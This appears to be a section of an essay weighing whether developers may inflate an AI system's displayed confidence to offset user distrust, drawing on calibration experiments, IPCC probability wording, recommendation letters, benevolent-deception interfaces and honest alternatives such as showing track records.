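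Some people distrust confident AI systems, and one study found that this depends on what the AI claims. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were truthful. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector, shown as a position on a slider. One half of the slider meant "lie" and the other half meant "truth", and positions closer to either end showed that the detector's confidence was higher. The researchers told one group that the detector was 89% accurate and the other group that it was 54% accurate.

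Participants rated statements that the detector classified as lies an average of 19 points closer to the truthful end of the 100-point scale than the detector did. For statements it classified as truthful, their ratings were only 5 points closer to the lie end. Their ratings differed more from the detector's when it was more confident that a statement was a lie. In the 89% group, a randomly chosen truthful statement got a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the detector alone, so people would have done better by copying the detector's ratings.

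The distance could grow with the detector's confidence even if confidence didn't put people off. Someone who always moves the slider halfway from the middle to the detector's position would end up 10 points from a verdict of 20 and 20 points from a verdict of 40, despite treating both the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would apply equally to verdicts of "truth", where the gap didn't vary significantly with confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying.

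Participants were also partly right to resist. The researchers assigned the detector's confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be correct than a hesitant one. In the 54% group, a very confident accusation was nearly worthless. (The finer pattern, in which accuracy and confidence jointly affected people's response to accusations, disappeared when the researchers included the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.)

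A developer can't measure how much users discount one kind of answer and apply the same correction to every kind. People may trust a chatbot too much when it fluently explains physics and too little when it says an insurance claim is fraudulent. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, also finds errors in both directions. In one study it covers, people who overrated their own ability took too little of an AI's advice. In another, people who used a language model for logic problems scored about three points higher but overestimated their scores by about four points.

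### One display for different users

Even on a single kind of question, users may interpret the displayed confidence differently. Suppose half of them subtract ten points from it and half take it literally. An honest display of 80% leaves the discounting users at 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.17, and the literal users at 80%, with a score of 0.16. A display of 90% swaps the two scores. The average is 0.165 either way, so the adjustment only moves the extra error from one half of the users to the other.

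More generally, let s be the share of users who discount by ten points, and let x be the number of points the developer adds. The average squared error, in points, is

s(10 − x)² + (1 − s)x².

This is smallest when x = 10s. If half of the users discount, the best display is 85%, which leaves the discounting users at 75% and the literal ones at 85%. It improves the average Brier score by 0.0025 compared with the honest display. But any x above zero makes the literal users' beliefs less accurate than an honest figure would. Adding the full ten points beats the honest display on average only if more than half the users discount.

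The figures from Li and Steyvers suggest a similar split if we keep the slope at its average and vary only baseline trust. Someone one standard deviation below average in trust would read a displayed 80% as 73%, and someone one standard deviation above would read it as 89%. Raising the display to 90% would move the less trusting person to 83%, which is closer to 80%, and the more trusting person to 94%, which is further from it.

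Kovach and colleagues found that when the AI said "More likely Over 21", participants who already put the chance of that above about 62% didn't change their estimates on average, while those who had been confident of the opposite changed theirs most. But only 47% of participants individually passed the test for having such a threshold. Users who have one may ignore any display that supports what they already think. A few users ignore the content of advice or react against it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), beliefs moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of trials. Some of those participants had probably misread which side the AI was on, since such misreadings were common among people who started out unsure.

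The inflated display gives the literal users false beliefs about the answer, the AI's record and the AI's own estimate, which raises the question of whether the developer knowingly deceives them. A developer who has seen the data knows that this will happen to about half the users, and so knowingly causes false beliefs. The developer also can't reply that those users' beliefs about the answer at least became more accurate.

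On the traditional definition, that is deception only if the developer intends it, and Ward and colleagues' test suggests the developer does not. If the literal users had already believed 90%, the developer would still have displayed 90% for the sake of everyone else. The developer's plan does not rely on their false belief, and the developer would be pleased if they subtracted ten points like the others. Someone who thinks deception requires intention can therefore say that the developer foresees and accepts this harm but does not deceive the literal users.

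Krauss's measure gives an odder result, because the developer could apparently avoid blame by not finding out who reads the figure literally. If the developer can't tell, the expected damage to any particular user is ½ × (−0.01) + ½ × 0.01 = 0. Once the developer learns that Tom is a literal reader, the expected damage to him is 0.01. But a short set of practice questions at sign-up might identify many of the literal readers, and a developer who could easily find out and chooses not to is surely responsible for the damage to them.

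The developer could instead give each user a different figure, showing Rosa 90% and Tom 80% for the same answer. If the developer has judged them correctly, both will be 80% confident in it. But colleagues who compared screens would see two confidence levels for the same answer, at most one of which could be the system's actual confidence.

### What users learn from experience

Participants in the dots experiment began with misleading ideas about the AI's confidence, but most soon corrected them. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, the share of correct judgements rose from 55% to 87% in the overconfident group, from 62% to 86% in the standard group, and from 62% to 88% in the underconfident group. In the reversed group, where higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right, it rose from 42% to 69%. But 44% of that group never really learned the pattern, compared with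 fewer than 15% in each of the others.

Li and Steyvers explain this with a simple learning rule. After each trial, the participant's error is δ = g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The participant then adjusts both parts of the line:

new b = b + α·δ

new w = w + α′·δ·log(c / (1 − c)).

The learning rates α and α′ can differ and depend on whether the AI was right. In the overconfident group, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after the AI's mistakes and 0.29 after its successes. The rate for sensitivity to confidence was 0.05 after mistakes and 0.55 after successes.

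For example, someone with the average starting values who sees a display of 90% thinks the answer is 89% likely to be right. If the answer is wrong, the error is −0.89 and they will put the next answer marked 90% at 82%; if it is right, they will put the next one at 92%. One wrong answer at this confidence therefore lowers their estimate more than twice as much as one right answer raises it.

By the end, baseline trust in the overconfident group had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, but participants' sensitivity to confidence had risen steeply. Together, the fitted values imply that participants ended up trusting an answer marked 80% more than they had at the start, and one marked 60% much less. The AI was overconfident on average, but answers marked 80% were right about 95% of the time, by the distributions that the researchers used to generate them, and answers marked 60% were almost always wrong.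 Participants had learned roughly which confidence level separated right answers from wrong ones. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that people learn to discount an inflated display, or that a developer would have to keep raising the figures to stay ahead of them.

Users would find it much harder to learn that a display is modestly inflated. If answers marked 90% are right 80% of the time, a user would have to check about 64 of them before the shortfall was twice its standard error. Many users never check that many, or never find out which answers were right. Li and Steyvers gave feedback immediately after every trial and acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback were delayed or absent.

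If users do get enough feedback, though, the effect depends on whether they are like Rosa or like Tom. With feedback, Rosa would learn to stop discounting an honest display but to keep discounting an inflated one. Either way, her belief about the answer ends up accurate, so the developer has no reason to keep raising the figure. Her belief becomes accurate sooner with the inflated display, but she is left with the false belief that the AI is overconfident.

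Tom believes the number he sees, so at first the inflated display makes him ten points too confident. In time he learns that a displayed 90% means 80%. His belief about the answer is then accurate, but he goes back to acting as though 80% were 70% and starts double-checking again. If the developer raises the display to 95% to stop him, he will learn what that means too. For users like Tom, the developer has to keep raising the display, which can't go above 100%, and each increase works only while the user's belief about the answer is false.

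Nizri and colleagues, whose correction suits people like Tom, found no significant change in trust between the first and last of their 20 cases. But they report no comparison of how people *acted* on the early and late cases, where the effect would appear.

### The missing experiment

A fairly ordinary experiment could decide most of this. Participants would answer questions with the help of an AI whose accuracy the researchers had already measured at each confidence level. Half would see calibrated confidence figures and half would see inflated ones. After seeing each figure, participants would say how likely the AI's answer was to be right, under a payment rule that rewards honesty, like the one Kovach and colleagues used. On separate questions, they would decide how much to bet on the AI's answer. Comparing their bets with their stated beliefs would show whether they discount like Rosa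 or like Tom.

The researchers would also occasionally ask participants what they thought the AI's own estimate was. Some participants would continue for several hundred questions, half of them with feedback and half without, to test whether the effect lasts.

The researchers should compare each stated belief with the known accuracy, instead of with whether that particular answer was right. The difference at issue is only 0.01 on the Brier score, while a single answer can change a user's score by 0.6. If they used outcomes, they would need roughly 3,300 answers per group for that difference to be twice its standard error, and more if each person's answers resemble one another. They should also report how many participants became less accurate, since an average could hide a large group of literal readers.

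Suppose participants report 70% confidence when shown 80%, and 80% when shown 90%. The running example would then describe real people, and the dispute would be about whether a false belief about the AI's estimate is enough for deception. If they instead report the 80% and 90% they were shown but bet too cautiously, the inflated display misleads them about the answer itself, and the defence based on accuracy fails.

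## How other adjusted messages are judged, and whether disclosure changes the verdict

Researchers have asked readers of climate reports how confident they think the source is, one of the questions missing from the AI experiments. Like the developer, climate scientists, referees, doctors and designers sometimes expect people to misread an accurate message. Some distort the message to compensate, but others have found ways to avoid doing so.

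### "Very likely" in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, and "virtually certain" above 99%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the report's authors meant, and the lowest and highest probabilities the authors could have meant.

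Among people who saw only the sentences, 3.1% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%. Among those who first saw the IPCC's table of definitions and could reopen it at any time with a click, 6.0% did.

A later survey collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people in every sample took the IPCC's probabilities to be closer to 50% than intended. Grist's *It's virtually certain that the IPCC needs to dump its "very likely"* reports that the scientists used "very likely" to mean 90% to 99%, while readers thought it meant 55% to 90%.

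These readers misunderstood what the scientists were claiming, whereas the trusting user in the running example knows what the AI is claiming and doesn't quite believe it. Suppose the scientists are 95% sure of a finding and write "very likely", and readers think they are 75% sure. The scientists could compensate by writing "virtually certain" instead. If readers took that to mean 95%, they would have a *true* belief about the scientists' confidence, whereas the inflated display gives the user a false belief about the AI's. But conscientious readers who looked up the phrase in the IPCC's table would be misled into thinking the scientists were more than 99% sure.

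Budescu and colleagues proposed the simpler approach of printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The international survey compared this format with the existing one, which defines the terms in a separate table. In all the languages, putting the numbers in the sentence made readers' estimates match the official meanings significantly better and helped readers distinguish between one term and the next. A developer who wants to explain a confidence figure should probably do so next to the figure, because few people will benefit from a note in the documentation.

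The other remedy is to change the definitions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) calculated the cut-offs that best fit American participants' everyday use of four probability phrases. They then checked these against how Australian and British participants had read the IPCC's sentences. About 40% of the readings agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of this improvement may be trivial, because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider, which makes readings more likely to fall within them but also makes the phrases less informative.

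Redefining the words is an open way to apply the idea that a signal means what its readers take it to mean. This suits "very likely", which has no exact meaning until somebody defines it, and the IPCC could publish the new table. The approach is unsuitable for "90%" because people already use that number in calculations.

Both remedies have critics. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the survey for the news site SciDev.Net, that cautious readings could dilute the IPCC's message, but two Indian IPCC authors disagreed over his suggestion. Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that attaching a range of numbers to a word doesn't make the word precise. But these disagreements are about clarity, and neither remedy requires scientists to claim more confidence than they have.

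### Recommendation letters

Hiring committees know that referees exaggerate, so they discount praise. If a referee thinks a student is good and writes "good", the committee will think the student is mediocre. To correct for this, many referees write "outstanding".

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, include recommendation letters and inflated grades among the applications of an economic model. A sender knows the true value x and wants readers, on average, to believe x + b. A share n of the readers are naive and believe whatever the sender reports. The rest know how much the sender inflates and subtract it. In equilibrium, the sender reports

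x + b/n.

Suppose a student's true quality is 6, and the referee wants readers to believe 7 on average. If half the readers are naive, the referee reports 8. The naive readers believe 8, while the others subtract two points and believe 6, so the average is 7. If only one reader in ten is naive, the referee must report 16 for the same average, which is possible because the model's scale has no top. So the fewer naive readers, the more the referee exaggerates and the more each naive reader is deceived.

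Suppose a referee thinks a candidate deserves a 6. A committee that expects the usual two points of inflation would read a reported 6 as a 4 and a reported 8 as a 6, while a naive committee would believe the 8. The same letter can therefore compensate for some readers' discounting and exaggerate to others, as can an AI's display of 90% confidence when some users discount it and others take it literally.

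The model also allows for readers who suspect exaggeration but misjudge how much there is. The trusting user is one of these.

Kartik and colleagues conclude that naive readers are deceived, but they define deception as causing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them to one's own advantage. A referee who inflates a letter to get a student a better job than the student deserves fits this definition. A referee who inflates a letter only so that the committee will judge the student accurately doesn't exploit a false belief, and neither does the developer in the running example.

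They also conclude from the model that a rule separating financial analysts from their firm's bankers protects naive investors by removing a motive to exaggerate. Sophisticated investors lose nothing, because they could decode the exaggeration anyway. A ban on inflated confidence displays would similarly protect users who take the figures literally. It might harm users who discount the figures out of habit, because they would keep discounting accurate figures until they noticed their mistake.

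An honest referee can avoid misleading either sophisticated or naive readers by writing that the student was among the best ten of the 200 the referee has taught. Referees can lie about that too, but the claim has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on how much praise other referees use.

### Openness about science

In the first two cases, people misread a particular statement, whereas the philosopher Stephen John is concerned about people who misread science as a whole. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent.

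The argument is that openness can mislead people who have false ideas about how science works. Someone who thinks good scientists never disagree or make judgement calls may take ordinary untidiness as a sign of fraud. The best-known example is from 2009, when hackers released emails between climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. One email mentioned a "trick" used in preparing a graph, and many readers thought the researchers had faked their results. Several inquiries found no fraud. An accurate view of scientists at work had made some people's beliefs about the climate less accurate. Presenting science to the public as tidier than it is would be the distortion that cancels this error.

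John proposes that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which is roughly saying something because it would be useful for people to believe it. It isn't obvious whether the developer breaks this rule. The developer wants users to be 80% confident, which the evidence supports, but displays 90% only for its effect on them.

In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall rejects epistemic paternalism, the view that experts may lie or conceal things to keep the public's trust, and counts John among its supporters. Moore (2018), replying to John, recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, a fear Moore describes as unsubstantiated. Moore takes this as a reminder that experts often distrust lay people, as well as the other way round.

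American doctors now normally tell patients their diagnosis, and few people want them to go back to withholding it. The history of that practice should worry the developer, because the doctors also thought, without having checked, that they knew how people would respond to the truth.

The worry that honesty can backfire is still reasonable. According to *Lying increases trust in science*, openness about good news raises the public's trust in science and openness about bad news lowers it, so at present the best way to increase trust is to lie. The paper's solution is to teach people that science was never infallible, which would correct their misreading without changing the message.

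Lying may also stop working once people suspect it. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), a commentary on how institutions explain their decisions, argues that trust begins to erode when people think someone is withholding information "for their own good". This is an observation, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the other argument, because concealment can raise trust until people discover it. A company that inflates its confidence figures can't count on hiding this for long, since anyone who compares enough of its answers with the facts can find out.

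### Benevolent deception in interfaces

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. They think researchers have concentrated on malicious deception and neglected cases where deception does some good.

Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes several examples from Adar's collection. In the 1960s, telephone switches occasionally connected people to the wrong number. Engineers let these calls go through instead of playing an error message, and most callers assumed they had misdialled. Amusement parks post signs that overstate waiting times. Some lifts have a "close door" button that does nothing.

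Hardly any of these messages correct a misreading. The caller who blames himself for a wrong number ends up with a false belief and no truer one. Robots for physical rehabilitation come closer. Researchers have experimented with robots that under-report how hard a patient is pushing, because some patients underestimate their own strength. Suppose a patient always stops when the screen reads 20, believing that this is her limit. If the screen reads 20 when she is really pushing at 25, she will push harder and may recover sooner. But she will still believe that 20 is her limit, and the reading will have reinforced that belief. The false reading improves what she does but not what she believes. An inflated display has the same effect on a user who believes the AI's figures but acts on them too cautiously. Shim and Arkin (2016) call robot deception for a person's own benefit "other-oriented"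 and have studied it in an experiment with elderly people.

Vice's *If my smartphone was really that smart it would lie to me* considers phones that mislead people who are always late, a case with almost the same structure as the running example. Suppose someone believes he can beat any estimated journey time by ten minutes. If the phone shows the true time of 30 minutes, he allows 20 and arrives late. If it shows 40, he allows 30 and arrives on time. Most people would probably find this harmless, and he might even ask for it. But a friend who sees the same screen and takes it literally will arrive ten minutes early.

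Adar and colleagues call the designs they describe benevolent because of whom they benefit, and don't deny that the designs are deceptive. A developer who borrows their term for the inflated display therefore concedes that it is deceptive and is arguing that the deception is justified.

Users can also like a design that is bad for them. *AI chatbots need 'deception mode'* (2026) reports an experiment in which 240 adults used a chatbot that delayed its answers by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay was unrelated to the question or the answer, but participants generally preferred the slower answers. Even if a company calls the delay benevolent, it makes users' beliefs less accurate if they conclude that slower answers are more reliable. In *Built to lie*, Monahan (2016) is more critical of such designs in general. He argues that deceptive systems, such as untrustworthy thermostats in hotels and workplaces,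 are a normal part of how technology works.

### Bok's test of publicity

In her 1978 book *Lying*, the philosopher Sissela Bok asks whether someone could defend a lie openly to reasonable people, including those it affects. She thinks liars can't rely on their own judgement, because they tend to exaggerate the good a lie will do and overlook the harm. A company that profits when people trust its product has an obvious incentive to make this mistake about its confidence figures.

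People can defend a practice in public without announcing every instance of it. A country can debate and approve the use of unmarked police cars without telling drivers which cars they are. Similarly, a developer could publish a policy of adjusting displayed confidence to account for how people read it, without marking each adjusted figure.

Whether users would accept the policy is less clear. Those who know they tend to distrust AI systems might. Those who take the figures literally would be accepting less accurate beliefs so that other people's could be more accurate, and the developer would have to explain why they couldn't have the unadjusted figure. Unmarked police cars can also be justified on the ground that speeding drivers have no right to a warning, but this doesn't apply to the display, because a user who looks at a confidence figure is asking for information.

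A referee who inflates letters can pass the test more easily. The referee could say openly that everyone uses "outstanding" for good students, and most committees would agree, though they might still wish the practice would stop. A doctor who concealed cancer diagnoses would have trouble defending this to patients, because most would want to know.

### Speedometers and wind chill

Some adjusted numbers are a matter of public record, and hardly anyone objects to them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 39* (2025), a set of vehicle standards from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, forbids a speedometer to show less than the car's true speed. In the official tests, it may show more, within the limits

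0 ≤ displayed speed − true speed ≤ 10% of true speed + 4 km/h.

A car travelling at 80 km/h may therefore display anything from 80 to 92 km/h. This seems to give the developer a precedent, since the law allows a display to be wrong in one direction for the user's benefit.

But the regulation allows for errors in the instrument, not in the driver's understanding of it. A perfectly accurate speedometer complies, and the only errors allowed are those that make people drive more slowly. The equivalent rule for an AI system would let displayed confidence fall slightly below the system's measured accuracy but never exceed it. Displaying 90% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time would break that rule.

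The same regulation is stricter about the odometer, which records the total distance a car has travelled. The reading must be within 4% of the true distance, and manufacturers have to protect it against manipulation. The stricter rule makes sense because people use the reading to price second-hand cars, so an error in either direction costs somebody money. Someone who budgets with a confidence figure needs it to be accurate for the same reason.

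"Feels like" temperatures are a better example of an adjustment for human reactions. At 2°C with a 30 km/h wind, the American and Canadian weather services' formula gives a wind chill of about −4°C. Someone who saw only the 2°C might imagine a calm day and dress too lightly. The adjusted figure corrects for this, and it deceives nobody because its label makes clear that it isn't the air temperature. Forecasts usually give the air temperature as well. A gardener worried about frozen pipes needs that figure, since wind can't cool a pipe below the temperature of the air around it.

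A developer would have trouble writing a similar label for the inflated display. Wind chill estimates how quickly exposed skin loses heat, but the displayed 90% isn't anyone's estimate. To be accurate, the developer would have to label it "the number that makes most people believe 80%".

### Would a labelled adjustment still work?

Suppose the developer displays 90% anyway, with a note beside it explaining that the system computed 80% and that the higher figure compensates for people's distrust. What users then believe depends on why they believed 70% when they saw a plain 80%. These are the results one would expect for three kinds of user, as illustrations rather than measurements:

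| The user | Plain 80% | 90% without the note | 90% with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the AI overstates its confidence by ten points | 70% | 80% | 70%, or 80% if the note removes the distrust |
| Reacts to the size of the number on the screen | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Takes the figure literally | 80% | 90% | 80% |

The note keeps the literal reader from ending up ten points too confident. It helps the distrustful user only if its explanation is convincing, and a convincing explanation should also work next to a plain 80%. So the inflated number is useful only for people who respond to it even when they know it is inflated. Such people may exist, as they seem to with open-label placebos, but nobody knows how many users of an AI system are like that.

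The experiments on inflated confidence can't settle the question, because neither Vodrahalli and colleagues nor Nizri and colleagues included a labelled display. A study described in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* tested a different kind of disclosure. Participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner who might be a bot, and the bots got better cooperation when participants were misled about what their partner was. This provides little evidence about confidence figures, because the disclosure concerned the partner's identity and cooperation isn't the same as an accurate belief. It does show that telling people the truth about an AI system can reduce the benefit of using it.

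If labelling the inflated display removed its effect, that would count against the unlabelled version under the hypothetical disclosure test. It wouldn't prove that the unlabelled version was wrong, since disclosure also spoils many harmless surprises.

### Honest ways to the same belief

The simplest alternative is to show users the system's record: "Of the last 1,000 answers with this score, 800 were right." Someone who suspects that the AI is overconfident can compare its stated confidence with its results and see that they match. With 1,000 answers, the observed share would rarely differ from the true rate by more than about two and a half percentage points by chance.

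Users would have to trust the company's count, and some wouldn't, though an independent auditor could help. More discouragingly, participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study ignored the advice about half the time, even though the researchers had told them roughly how accurate it was. But a separate record for each level of confidence would show users which answers deserve more trust, which an overall record doesn't.

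Practice with feedback may be better at correcting large misunderstandings, as it was for most people in the dots experiment. Before relying on the system, a new user could practice on old questions with known answers. This would quickly teach them that answers marked 95% are right much more often than answers marked 55%, but it wouldn't reliably teach them the difference between 70% and 80%.

A developer could also tell users that the figures have matched the system's accuracy and don't need correcting. The climate research suggests putting this statement beside the figure. To keep it true, the developer would have to measure the system's calibration again whenever the model or the kind of question changes. A developer who inflates the figures would need to do the same, and also keep measuring how users react.

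None of this would help a user who already believes that an answer is 80% likely to be right but is too cautious in acting on it. For that user, the most useful second figure is about the decision. Suppose that checking an answer takes 15 minutes and always catches a mistake, and that an uncaught mistake wastes an hour. If an answer is 80% likely to be right, not checking it wastes an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, so checking isn't worth the time. If it is 70% likely to be right, the average loss is 18 minutes, and the user should check.

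The software could display 80% and add that, on average, checking takes more time than it saves. The user might disagree, perhaps because an uncaught mistake would be embarrassing as well as slow to fix, and could then enter a higher figure for how much a mistake matters. The probability would stay accurate for anyone else. The developer would be trying to change the user's decision by giving a reason, which the inflated figure doesn't provide.

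These alternatives might not work as well as a false number. Researchers could test this by adding two groups to the experiment proposed earlier, one that saw 80% with the system's record at that level and one that saw 90% with a note explaining the adjustment. If the record brought people's beliefs to 80%, the developer would not need to inflate the number. If people still believed 70% after seeing either honest display, and only 90% without the note moved them to 80%, the developer would be in much the same position as Cohen's storyteller, who can't get people to believe a true story without changing some of the details.
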